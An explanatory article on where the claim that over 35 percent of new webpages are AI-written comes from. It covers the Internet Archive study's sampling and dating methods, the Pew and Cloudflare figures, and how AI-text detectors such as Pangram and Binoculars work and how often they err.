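# The finding that over 35 percent of new webpages are written by AI

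## What was reported in July 2026 and what it rested on

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with internet access has been able to generate fluent text on request. Much of that text ends up on the web, and researchers have tried to measure how much. One often repeated answer is that "over 35 percent of new webpages are AI-written". The wording comes from the subheading of *If You’re Reading This, You’re Probably an AI Bot*, an article that the technology news site Gizmodo published in July 2026. In the same subheading, Gizmodo adds that these pages are "increasingly AI-consumed as well", meaning that programs now do much of the reading.

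Gizmodo took both claims from other sources. Its article was mainly about Google, which now answers many searches with AI-written summaries, and the danger this poses to websites that depend on advertising. The article cited the two statistics as background, and its versions of both differ in meaning from the originals.

### Where the 35 percent came from

Further down, the article attributes the first figure to "a study from earlier this year" and words it differently: over 35 percent of new *websites* were *AI generated*. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is by four researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University. They took pages that the Internet Archive had first stored between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran them through a detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether a language model,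 the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote or edited a text. They concluded that by mid-2025 roughly 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT. Text is AI-generated if a language model wrote all or almost all of it, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model then substantially edited or extended it.

The paper is a preprint, which its authors posted before any journal published it. The preprint version is dated 14 April 2026, but the librarian Gary Price had already spotted the paper on the code-sharing site GitHub by 11 April (Price, 2026, *New Research*).

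Gizmodo's "over 35 percent" probably comes from the last month in the data, May 2025. Root-Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?* gives that month's figure as 35.3 percent, of which 17.6 points were fully AI-generated. "Over 35 percent" is therefore defensible for that one month if "AI-written" includes text that a person wrote and a model reworked. But the body of the Gizmodo article uses the phrase "AI generated", and if that means fully AI-generated, the figure is about double what it should be.

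The larger problem is that the article stated the figure in the present tense in July 2026, about 14 months after the data ended. The share had climbed steeply from zero during the study period, so the true figure for July 2026 may well have been higher than the headline's, though the study cannot show whether it was.

Some earlier coverage had confused the period in a different way, by applying the final share to the whole period. 404 Media's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* brought the result to general readers in April, and Slashdot's post of the same title described it as a third of all websites created since 2022. The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) likewise applied the 35 percent to everything uploaded between August 2022 and May 2025. But 35 percent was the share only at the end of that period. If the share had risen in a straight line from zero at the end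 of 2022, with equal numbers of new sites each month, the average up to May 2025 would have been about 17 or 18 percent. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* specified that the figure was for English-language sites that were "fully or partially" AI-generated by mid-2025.

### Where "AI-consumed" came from

The second claim rests on a blog post by Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and filter out attacks. In the post, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote that "more than 50% of traffic on the Internet is now non-human". Gizmodo quoted the sentence and concluded that new websites are "apparently, more than 50% AI-consumed".

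That conclusion takes two steps that the Cloudflare figure does not support. The first equates "non-human" traffic with AI. This traffic comes from bots, meaning any programs that request webpages automatically, with or without AI. GeekWeek's *Internet zalany przez AI slop. Coraz trudniej odróżnić wypowiedź człowieka od bota*, an article on a Polish news portal, notes that bots include programs that index pages for search engines or monitor security. Most of these existed long before ChatGPT. The second step applies a figure for the whole internet to new websites. Cloudflare counted traffic to sites of every age, and its post gives no separate figure for new sites or the AI-written pages on them.

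Some of the confusion came from the source itself. Weiss and her co-authors wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed the 50 percent threshold, although AI agents, which browse and act on websites to carry out a user's task, are only one kind of bot. Cloudflare also has a stake in the finding, since it sells publishers tools for controlling AI companies' access to their pages. Neither point makes the count wrong. More than 20 percent of the web is behind Cloudflare's network, and *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites other firms that also find more bots than people online, though they disagree about when bots overtook people.

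The theory in Osmonbekov's title, that bots and automated accounts have replaced most human activity online, helps explain why the two claims spread so well together. According to GeekWeek, one of the theory's founding texts was a forum post from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things and come from different years, though a headline about machines both writing and reading webpages fits the theory neatly.

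### The August report with the same number

A second 35 percent figure appeared on 20 August 2026, in a Pew Research Center analysis of almost half a million English-language pages, the latest of them collected in July 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of the July pages, and in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The Japanese blogger kaztaira gives the unrounded figures as 9.6 and 35 percent in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査 「AIだらけ」リンクトインは100万人が「スロップ」通報* (2026).

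The Pew report came out the month after the Gizmodo article, so it can't have been the source, though it is easy to mistake for it. Both give the same number, the pages Pew studied date from the month of the Gizmodo headline, and Pew, unlike the April researchers, used the word "webpages". Later headlines add to the confusion. TechRadar's headline on the Pew report, *The death of the human web?*, sounds much like Gizmodo's subheading. Pew cited the April study as consistent with its own result, and Western Standard's *AI now writes a third of the internet's new content* gave both figures without explaining how they differ. The same article changed Pew's "signs of AI authorship" to "almost certainly written by AI", a much stronger claim than Pew made.

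### Pages, sites and the programs that collect them

A webpage is one document at one address, such as example.com/recipes/soup. A website is a set of pages under one name. A domain is the registered name, here example.com. Its owner can run several sites on it by adding a prefix, as in shop.example.com. Engineers call each of these full names a host.

Neither of Gizmodo's words quite fits the April study. The study sampled addresses of individual pages but took no more than one from each host, so each "website" is a single page representing a site. It selected pages by the date the Internet Archive first stored their addresses, so a new article on a twenty-year-old site can count as a newly published website.

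Researchers collect webpages in bulk through crawls. A crawl is one pass of a program that starts from a list of known addresses, requests each page, stores a copy, and adds any new links it finds to the list. It stops when it runs out of new links or, much more often, out of time or storage. A crawl will probably miss pages that nothing links to and most of what is behind a login or paywall, including much of what people write to each other online.

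Site owners can also try to block crawlers. The traditional method is a robots.txt file, which lists what bots should not access, but bots can ignore it. Cloudflare can block them outright, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network. This change came after the April study's data ended but a year before the latest pages in Pew's sample, so such blocking could have affected the Pew sample more.

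Two archives supply most of the evidence on AI-written pages, and they differ in what they are good for.

Common Crawl, the source of Pew's pages, is a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. Its archive holds about 300 billion pages, according to kaztaira. AI developers use it widely to train language models, so site owners who object to such training have a reason to block its crawler. Each crawl collects old and new pages together, which makes it useful for studying the web as a whole at a given moment. It is less useful for identifying new pages, because the crawl date shows only when the crawler visited a page, and the page may have been there for ten years.

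The Wayback Machine is the Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of webpages, where anyone can enter an address and see how the page looked in the past. Its index lists every stored page with the time of each copy. The earliest copy gives only a rough date for when a page was created, because the page can exist for months before the archive first visits it. Dolezal and colleagues also note that the archive's capacity to crawl has grown over the years and that popular domains are overrepresented, and they designed their sampling to counter both problems.

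Researchers can't avoid these problems by drawing pages at random from a full list of the web, because no such list exists. Registries track domains but not individual pages, which owners add, rewrite and delete without telling anyone. Many sites also generate pages on demand from a database, as when a customer filters a shop's shoes by size and colour, so the number of possible addresses has no clear upper limit. Dolezal and colleagues could at best aim for a close to random sample of the public pages that the Internet Archive had stored. Any claim about "the internet" based on that sample assumes that the pages the archive missed resemble the ones it stored.

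### Why text became cheap

Well before 2022, putting a page online cost very little, but writing it was expensive. Language models that could produce passable prose already existed, but Dolezal and colleagues note that people mostly used the early ones through programming interfaces. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, required only a typed request. Bestvater and colleagues report that by 2026 around half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 24 percent said they used them daily.

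According to GeekWeek, the more items someone publishes for advertising money, the better the chance that one of them becomes popular. Publishing more once meant paying editors and photographers, but now it takes an AI tool, a few commands and software that posts the results automatically. If an extra page costs next to nothing, it pays to publish it even when hardly anyone will read it. Dolezal and colleagues also think that economic incentives drive the growth more than any coordinated campaign does.

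The same researchers also mention people who write in a second language or struggle with reading and writing, and who might not publish at all without a model's help. A detector that counts AI-assisted text can flag a small firm's "About us" page that its owner drafted and polished with a chatbot, as well as an article that no one read before it went online.

### What the headline leaves open

The April study and Pew define "new" pages differently. The April study looked at pages month by month, so its 35 percent describes what was appearing around May 2025. Pew's figure covers everything published since ChatGPT's release, a period of more than three and a half years that includes the first months, when few people had started using the tool. The same percentage can therefore reflect quite different rates of change.

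AI's share also depends on whether one counts sites or pages. If one site publishes 50,000 machine-made articles and a hundred hand-written blogs publish one post each, AI accounts for about 1 percent of the sites but more than 99 percent of the pages. Readers might reasonably want a count weighted by how many people see each page, but neither the April study nor the Pew report attempts one.

It is also unclear how much AI use makes a text AI-written. Most people would not use the term for a letter that had been spell-checked, but they would for an article that a model composed from a one-line prompt. Much current writing falls between the two. A detector analyzes only the finished wording, so it cannot show whose ideas the text contains or whether anyone checked them.

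"Consumed" is the vaguest word of all, because a program may copy a page to train a model, fetch it to answer somebody's question a second later, or open it to book a table for a user. A person is waiting for the result in the last two cases, but perhaps never in the first. Cloudflare cannot always tell these uses apart, since by its own account over a third of the crawler activity it sees comes from bots that mix several purposes.

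## How the Internet Archive study arrived at 35 percent

To estimate how much new web text comes from language models, Dolezal and colleagues collected pages with approximate dates from the Wayback Machine and classified their text with Pangram v3, a commercial detector. Before running the detector, they chose which pages to keep and which part of each page to test, and those choices determine what the 35 percent measures.

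### Choosing the addresses

The sampling method comes from an earlier project on how long webpages last, described in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 27.3 million addresses from the archive's index. Two of them, Sawood Alam and Mark Graham of the Internet Archive, also worked on the April study.

The full index is too big to sample from directly. In 2021 it had 1.75 trillion lines, one for every stored copy of every address, sorted by address. For quick lookups, the archive also keeps a short index with every 6,000th line. Garg and colleagues started from this short index, and Dolezal and colleagues did the same with its May 2025 version.

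Because the index is not sorted by date, the researchers had to look up the first stored copy of each address. They then grouped the addresses by the month of that first copy and aimed for 10,000 per month.

Dolezal and colleagues call this stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and drawing from each group separately. They name four dimensions: time of first archiving, file type, address depth and top-level domain (the ending, such as .com or .org). In practice, they used file type and depth as filters. They kept only ordinary HTML pages whose first copy had loaded without an error. They dropped addresses with more than three parts after the domain name (example.com/recipes/soup has two) or more than two query parameters (settings after a question mark, such as a shoe size on a shop's site). They give no quotas for top-level domains.

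The last step was to stop big sites from dominating. From a domain with N addresses, Garg and colleagues had kept K × log(N) + 1, rounded, or all N if that was fewer, with K between 1 and 5 depending on the year. They therefore kept only about twice as many addresses from a domain with a million as from one with a thousand. The main text of the April study describes this logarithmic rule, but Dolezal and colleagues explain in an appendix that they kept only one address per host instead.

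### From a stored page to one paragraph

For each address, the researchers downloaded the oldest stored copy, so the text matched the date. If someone published a page in 2022 and had a chatbot rewrite it in 2024, the study would still use the 2022 wording.

A program called Trafilatura then separated the main text from menus, headers and footers. The researchers split this text into paragraphs, kept only the longest one, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. This also removed most of the banners and error messages that the Wayback Machine adds to stored pages, since these are usually short. Finally, they used a language-detection program to discard everything not in English.

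Pangram v3 estimated what fractions of each remaining text were fully AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. The researchers counted a website as fully AI-generated if the fully AI-generated fraction exceeded a threshold that they don't state.

The researchers also don't report how many pages they classified after applying the length and language filters. The Decoder describes the study as covering roughly 10,000 addresses a month, but that was the target for the sampling stage, before filtering. The loss probably matters little for random error. A result of 35 percent would have a margin of error of about one percentage point with 10,000 pages in a month, and about three with 1,000. Chance therefore can't explain a rise from zero to 35 percent. Systematic errors in the choice of pages are a bigger concern, and a larger sample would not fix them.

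### The rise from zero

The share was close to zero from August to November 2022 and climbed after the release of ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues put the final level at "roughly 35%" in the abstract, but in the results section they write "as much as 35%" of a given month's websites. The second wording suggests that 35 percent was the highest monthly share in the first half of 2025, not the average.

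The paper's text does not give figures as precise as the 35.3 and 17.6 percent in some press reports, and the margin of error is too large for the decimals to mean much. The curves in the paper's chart are smoothed, so each month's value partly depends on the months around it.

The months before ChatGPT provide a check on the detector. If it often mistook human writing for AI, it would have flagged many pages from that period too. It flagged almost none, which suggests that it rarely made this mistake, at least with the way people wrote in 2022. Some machine-written text could still have been online at the time. A commenter on Slashdot objected to "up from zero", saying that search-engine spammers already had AI-based tools for rewriting articles. In the researchers' own tests, Pangram v3 also failed to detect the output of two older OpenAI models.

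### What counts as newly published

A webpage's true publication date is often unavailable, so Garg and colleagues consider the date of its first stored copy a reasonable substitute. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data for training AI models, calls the archive date "only an upper bound" because the page may be older. How much older is hard to determine. The same study looked up a million image addresses and found archive dates for only 22.7 percent of them, though coverage may well be worse for images than for pages.

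If a page went online in 2015 but the archive first found it in May 2025, the April study would count it as new in May 2025, although its text is almost certainly human-written. Pages like this lower the measured AI share. If one in five of the May 2025 pages were older than ChatGPT, the 35 percent would correspond to about 44 percent of the pages that were actually new. Shorter delays also lower the share, but by less. For example, a page from 2023 that the archive first found in 2025 comes from a time when fewer people were publishing AI text.

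Such late discoveries are normal in crawling. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) treats a series of crawls as repeated partial samples of a changing set of addresses. An address that shows up for the first time may be new, or earlier crawls may have missed it.

Redesigns cause a similar problem when a site moves its old articles to new addresses, because the archive treats each one as a new page, even if the text is ten years old. This also lowers the AI share, unless the owner had a model rewrite the articles during the move. Garg and colleagues tested a simpler case, in which a homepage has a second address such as example.com/index.html. They checked 54,136 homepages for two common variants, and each variant had an earlier first date than the main address in only about half a percent of cases. Duplicate homepage addresses are therefore probably a minor issue, but the test doesn't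 measure how often whole sites move.

The study also misses new text at old addresses, because the researchers only used addresses that the archive first stored in 2022 or later. If the archive first stored a page in 2012 and its owner replaced the text with AI writing in 2024, the page is not in the sample. This probably also makes the AI share lower than it would be in a count of all newly published text.

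A site that generates thousands of addresses can contribute only one to the sample, or perhaps one per month, since the paper doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each month separately. Compared with a count of pages, the limit lowers the AI share when the site is a content farm and raises it when the site is a busy forum where people write their own posts. An operator who spreads AI text over a thousand cheap domains would still raise the figure, because each domain has its own chance of entering the sample.

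Pages that the archive never visits can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on what they contain. Leaving out private groups and subscriber-only articles probably makes the AI share too high, if people write most of that material, while leaving out spam pages that nobody links to probably makes it too low. Garg and colleagues note that crawlers are more likely to find pages with many incoming links, and that users also submit pages from well-known sites by hand.

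The New York Times, The Guardian and Reddit have recently started blocking the Wayback Machine because they fear that AI companies will use it to copy their content, according to a post on the Internet Archive's blog. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) covered the trend in February 2026, well after the study's data ended. Even in a later version of the study, losing these three sites would hardly change the result, since no host counts for more than one page, but losing thousands of smaller sites would matter.

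Overall, errors in dating probably make the 35 percent too low, while gaps in coverage could push it either way.

Other methods of dating pages have different weaknesses. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, added "Last-Modified" timestamps to the index of a Common Crawl archive. These can show when a page last changed, but correcting a typo may make an old page look recent. Pew Research Center used the publication dates in pages' code, but only about 10 to 15 percent of pages had one, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. Pew still arrived at a figure similar to the Internet Archive study's, which is somewhat reassuring because the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

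### Why it is not a share of sites or words

The study judges each website by one paragraph from one page. If a site has 400 handwritten recipes but the sample includes an "About us" page that the owner polished with a chatbot, the whole site counts as AI-assisted. A site with 400 generated recipes can also count as human-written if the sample includes the one page the owner wrote.

Across thousands of sites, some of these errors cancel out. The 35 percent can be read as the chance that a page that passed the filters, from a new batch of sites, has AI wording in its longest paragraph. The share of sites with at least some AI text is probably higher, because checking more pages per site would find more of it. The share of sites that are mostly AI text could be lower. To find the AI share of all words, the researchers would have needed to analyze whole pages and give long ones more weight.

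The limit on depth also affects which page represents a site. Many newspapers and some blogs put the year, month, day and title in a page's address. That makes at least four parts after the domain name, so the study excludes these pages. Homepages and company descriptions usually have addresses short enough to be included. Small firms may be especially likely to write such pages with a chatbot. If so, the limit makes the AI share higher than it would be if the study included all pages.

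### Short pages and other languages

A 100-word paragraph is long for the web. News writers often start a new paragraph after a sentence or two, and many product pages and forum posts have no long paragraphs at all. Some pages drop out for technical reasons. Garg and colleagues point out that sites like Twitter load their text separately, so the stored HTML file may contain almost none of it.

This matters for the headline because "new webpages" includes pages that were too short to test. Suppose that only 40 percent of new English pages had a long enough paragraph. The study would have found AI text on 14 percent of all new English pages (35 percent of 40 percent) and would provide no information about the other 60 percent. The AI share among short pages could be much lower, for example if many of them are just prices and contact details. It could also be higher, because chatbots often write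 in bullet points and short paragraphs, and the length rule may have excluded some AI-written pages for that reason.

Restricting the sample to English has a practical advantage because the archive covers other languages less well. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found archived copies of 72 percent of English pages, compared with 53 percent of Arabic, 36 percent of Danish and 33 percent of Korean ones. A sample of Korean pages would therefore depend much more on which ones the archive happened to store. Still, the 35 percent applies only to English, and the AI share could be quite different in languages that chatbots write less well or that publishers mostly use machine translation to publish in.

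### How close this comes to a random draw

Dolezal and colleagues aim to approximate a uniform random draw, in which every archived page has the same chance of selection. Garg and colleagues were more cautious about their original version. They doubt that any collection of webpages is unbiased or representative, and recommend choosing which biases to reduce and acknowledging the rest.

One reason the sample is not uniform is that the short index favours pages the archive visits often. The short index contains every 6,000th line of the full index, which has one line for each stored copy. An address with a single copy therefore has a 1 in 6,000 chance of appearing in the short index, an address with 600 copies has a 1 in 10 chance, and one with more than 6,000 copies is certain to appear.

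This bias may also have made the rise look steeper than it was. By the May 2025 index, a page first archived in August 2022 had had almost three years to accumulate copies, while a page from April 2025 had had a few weeks. The early months of the sample are therefore weighted more heavily towards pages that were archived repeatedly. If AI-generated sites tend to disappear quickly, the study may have missed more of them from 2023 than from 2025. The figure for the final months would be less affected.

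The limit of one page per host reduces the dominance of popular sites, but it favors pages on tiny sites. The only page on a tiny site is far more likely to be selected than any given page on a site with 10,000 pages, and there are many tiny sites. In the yearly samples that Garg and colleagues drew, nearly 70 percent of domains had just one address. They removed 90 percent of these domains for most years, reasoning that such sites are often short-lived, rarely visited or by-products of large-scale crawling. Dolezal and colleagues don't mention whether they did the same. If they kept them all, obscure sites could make up most of the sample, and the 35 percent would be a poor guide to what people see when they browse.

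The method would also fail if the archive changed where it looks for pages. Monthly targets control the number of addresses but not the kinds of sites they come from. If the archive had started crawling many more newly registered domains in 2024, for instance, the AI share in the sample could have risen even if the web hadn't changed. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published data don't rule it out.

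One way to test for such problems is to collect addresses from other sources and check which ones the archive has. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012) reports a check of this kind, made in 2010 and 2011 with addresses from a web directory, search engines, a bookmarking site and a link shortener. Running a detector on both the archived and the missing pages in such a sample would show whether the missing ones contain more or less AI text, but Dolezal and colleagues don't report doing this.

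### Plans for a continuous count

Co-author Maty Bohacek told 404 Media that the researchers were working with the Internet Archive on "a continuous tool" to replace the paper's fixed snapshot, The Decoder reported. The team does not appear to have published any results from it by early December 2026.

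## What counts as AI-written text and how detectors find it

The 35 percent figure depends on the detector as well as the sample. Researchers use different thresholds for how much AI involvement makes a text AI-written, and their detectors have to identify that involvement from the wording alone. All detectors make mistakes, and some make them far more often on ordinary webpages than in tests.

### From corrected grammar to generated pages

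People ask chatbots to edit text more often than to write it from scratch. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it.

Definitions of AI-assisted text differ on how much editing counts. If only substantial editing counts, a blog post is still human-written after a chatbot corrects its grammar. Pangram, the company behind the detector in the April study, is stricter. Version 3.1 of its detector has four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists spelling and grammar fixes under light assistance, and a text counts as human-written only if any AI help was "extremely minor".

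Text is harder to classify when a person writes an outline of ten points and a model expands it into 800 words. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas (what the author decided to say) from its prose (the words). In this case the ideas are human and the prose is AI. Pangram classifies the prose, so it would probably label the result fully AI-generated. If someone instead puts a model's ideas in their own words, a prose detector should label the text human. Some newer tools estimate where the ideas came from. In tests by Desai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol identified the source of the ideas correctly 90 percent of the time. The April study and Pew's report measured only prose.

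If a person writes a page in Portuguese and a program translates it into English, the program has chosen every English word. Emi and colleagues classify translation as light assistance. But when they tested how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, they counted academic texts that had gone through Google Translate as human.

An online shop might use a database to fill in a product template such as "This [colour] jacket is made of [material]". No language model is involved, even if the sentence appears on a thousand pages. If a model then adds a two-sentence description of each jacket, the page contains human and AI passages with a clear boundary between them, which Thai and colleagues call heterogeneous mixed text. In homogeneous mixed text, such as a person's paragraph paraphrased by a model, individual words can't be clearly attributed to either one. Emi and colleagues warn that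 templated writing and bullet-point lists are more likely than other text to cause false alarms in detectors.

### Where the studies draw the line

The 35 percent that Dolezal and colleagues report combines two of Pangram v3's three classes, AI-generated and AI-assisted. It can therefore include a page that its owner wrote and a chatbot only lightly edited.

Bestvater and colleagues at Pew used an open version of Pangram that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored 0.2 or more, a threshold they chose because it brought the results close to those of Pangram's commercial version 3.3. A score of 0.2 doesn't mean that AI wrote a fifth of the page. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the same scale differently, treating scores below 0.16 as human, scores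 from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. By that standard, Pew's count includes AI-generated pages and most AI-edited ones.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also ran the open Pangram model, on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They set its cut-off so that it flagged 1 percent of the human-written texts in a test collection. They call any text that a language model wrote or revised "AI-generated", including AI-assisted text.

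Other researchers use stricter definitions. The search-marketing firm Graphite counts articles that are "primarily AI-generated", with a threshold of half the text. He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, look for whole websites whose prose is mostly machine-generated, and try to exclude sites that people wrote and then polished with a model.

The choice of what counts as AI-written can matter more than any detector error. In a hypothetical set of 100 pages, people wrote 60 without help, and a model lightly edited 20, heavily rewrote 10, and generated 10 from scratch. A perfect detector would report 10 percent if it counted only generated pages, 20 percent if it also counted the heavily rewritten ones, and 40 percent if it counted any AI involvement.

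### Trained classifiers

There are two main types of detector. The first is the trained classifier, which learns from texts of known origin. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the first version of Pangram, a neural network, was trained. Emi and Spero matched human texts with machine-written counterparts, called "synthetic mirrors", so that the network would learn differences in style and not just topic. They also searched for human texts that the network wrongly flagged and trained it further on those.

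Thai and colleagues found that the version of Pangram that predated EditLens gave almost every text a score close to 0 or 1, even if a model had only polished it. They built EditLens to measure how much a model had edited a text.

The researchers started with human texts from before the chatbot era, including product reviews, short stories, news articles and educational webpages. Three language models wrote a counterpart to each text and edited the originals. The editing instructions came from a list of 303, which ranged from correcting the grammar to adding vivid imagery. The researchers then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the distance between the two lists.

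Next they turned the distance into a score. A distance of 0.03 or less counts as 0, because such edits are too small to matter, and a distance of 0.15 or more counts as 1. In between, the score is

score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

so a distance of 0.09 gives a score of 0.5. Finally, they trained a language model to predict this score from the edited text alone. Nobody has the unedited original of a typical webpage, so the detector would be useless on the web without this last step.

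A score of 0.5 therefore means that the wording resembles that of texts about halfway between untouched by a model and completely rewritten by one. It doesn't measure the share of words that AI wrote or the probability that AI was involved. Some signs of AI editing are easy to spot. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" is about 21 times as common.

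Thai and colleagues' best models distinguished human writing from text with any AI involvement with 94 percent accuracy on the team's own test texts. When human experts edited chatbot drafts, scores dropped for 89 percent of the drafts, and the average drop was 0.33. So someone who revises AI text thoroughly can move it towards the human end of the scale.

Pangram released smaller EditLens models for research. One, based on Meta's Llama 3.2, is the open Pangram model that Pew used, as did Visokay and colleagues. The commercial versions divide a long text into overlapping windows, label each one and combine the results. To avoid false alarms, Emi and colleagues tuned version 3.1 to be one-fifth as likely to flag a human text as to miss an AI one.

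### Binoculars and perplexity

The second type needs no training examples and instead measures how predictable a text is. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known detector of this type, Binoculars.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). Perplexity measures how well it predicted the actual words. Suppose the model gave the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Because there are three words, we take the cube root, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

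Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, meaning that a language model can predict it more easily. A detector that relies only on low perplexity can still miss AI text, as Hans and colleagues show, because perplexity also depends on the prompt. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The text's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine writing, because a model that is given the answer without the request assigns a low probability to a capybara studying black holes.

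Binoculars corrects for the topic with a second quantity, cross-perplexity. Two closely related models read the same text, and cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. It is high when even a machine would have found the next word hard to predict. The score is

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

For example, suppose that at one point in the text both models give "stars" a probability of 50 percent, and "planets" and "grass" 25 percent each. A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.69 for "stars" and 1.39 for each of the others. The average surprise, weighted by probability, is 1.04. If the text continues with "stars", the ratio is 0.69 / 1.04, or 0.67. If it continues with "grass", the ratio is 1.33. Over a few hundred words, a writer who keeps choosing words the models rate as probable gets a low score.

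Binoculars flags a text as AI-written if it scores below 0.901. It correctly flagged the capybara text, which scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues report that it caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts and flagged 0.01 percent of human ones.

Detecting AI text by its predictability has two weaknesses that matter on the web. Language models have memorized some famous human texts, which makes these texts highly predictable. He, Ardi and colleagues found that their Binoculars-based system flagged a site that hosts the Bible. AI-assisted text also tends to keep much of its human author's unpredictability. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught only 34 percent of texts that people and a language model wrote together, while open Pangram caught 94 percent.

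### How often detectors are wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written, and sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Raising the cut-off score for flagging a text usually lowers both.

Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 after comparing it with Binoculars and two free programs, Desklib and DivEye. They varied the text's length, its language and the model that had written it, and checked whether embedding the text in a page's HTML code affected detection.

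On texts of 1 to 10 words, Binoculars caught 62 percent of the AI texts but flagged 35 percent of the human ones. Above 50 words, all the detectors except DivEye were close to perfect. Embedding AI text in HTML lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 100 to 89 percent but didn't affect Pangram's. Binoculars did worst on text from Claude, while Pangram did equally well on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Pangram was also the only one of the four detectors that clearly separated human from AI text in all five languages tested (English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish).

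These tests were good enough for choosing a detector but too small for measuring its error rate. The length test used 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths. A detector that makes no mistakes on 20 human texts could still have a false-positive rate above 10 percent. The near-zero result for the months before ChatGPT is better evidence that Pangram v3 rarely flags human writing. The tests also compared fully AI-generated text with fully human text, so they provide little evidence of how well detectors handle AI-assisted text, which makes up about half of the 35 percent if the press figures are right.

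Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on a much larger scale, using pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2022. Since hardly any of these pages could contain AI text, they treated every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages, although its cut-off was set to flag 1 percent by mistake. It flagged 28.5 percent of the bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language. The mistakes clustered on particular domains, so the detector was probably reacting to site templates as well as to the writing.

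The rate varied a lot with the kind of page, and Binoculars had trouble with different pages:

| Pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com domains | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov domains | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu domains | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Short pages (500–900 characters) | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Long pages (1,800 characters or more) | 5.9% | 1.3% |
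| Domains with the most important incoming links | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |

To check whether some of the flagged pages did contain early machine text, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages. It flagged only 2, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. The open model's flags were therefore almost certainly mistakes. The two detectors come from the same company, but their false-positive rates differ so much that figures for one are little help in judging the other.

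Visokay and colleagues used collections of known AI text to measure sensitivity. Open Pangram caught about 72.5 percent of the fully AI-generated English texts. The researchers excluded the EditLens test texts, which would have raised the figure to 90 percent, because the detector had trained on very similar material. In other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36.3 percent. Pangram 4 caught 70.8 percent of the same non-English texts, so most of what the open model missed was detectable. Over half of the non-English webpages in the study were in languages that none of the test collections covered, so sensitivity for those languages is unknown.

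Pangram reports much lower error rates for its commercial products. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent and says that the detector misses 0.34 percent of AI texts. The false-positive rate is broadly consistent with the 2 flags in 20,100 pages, but the miss rate looks too low for the web. Visokay and colleagues' results imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13 percent of the AI texts in RAID, a widely used English test collection, though many of those texts came from models of around 2023. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram missed 31.4 percent of 105 articles from sites with a reputation for publishing AI text, and GPTZero missed about 30 percent. Some of those articles may have been written by people, in which case the detectors missed fewer.

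Detectors are less reliable on mixed text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero when only the label "AI" counts as a flag, but a much higher rate for Pangram when "mixed" counts too. The April study's figure for fully AI-generated pages is therefore probably more reliable than its combined figure of 35 percent.

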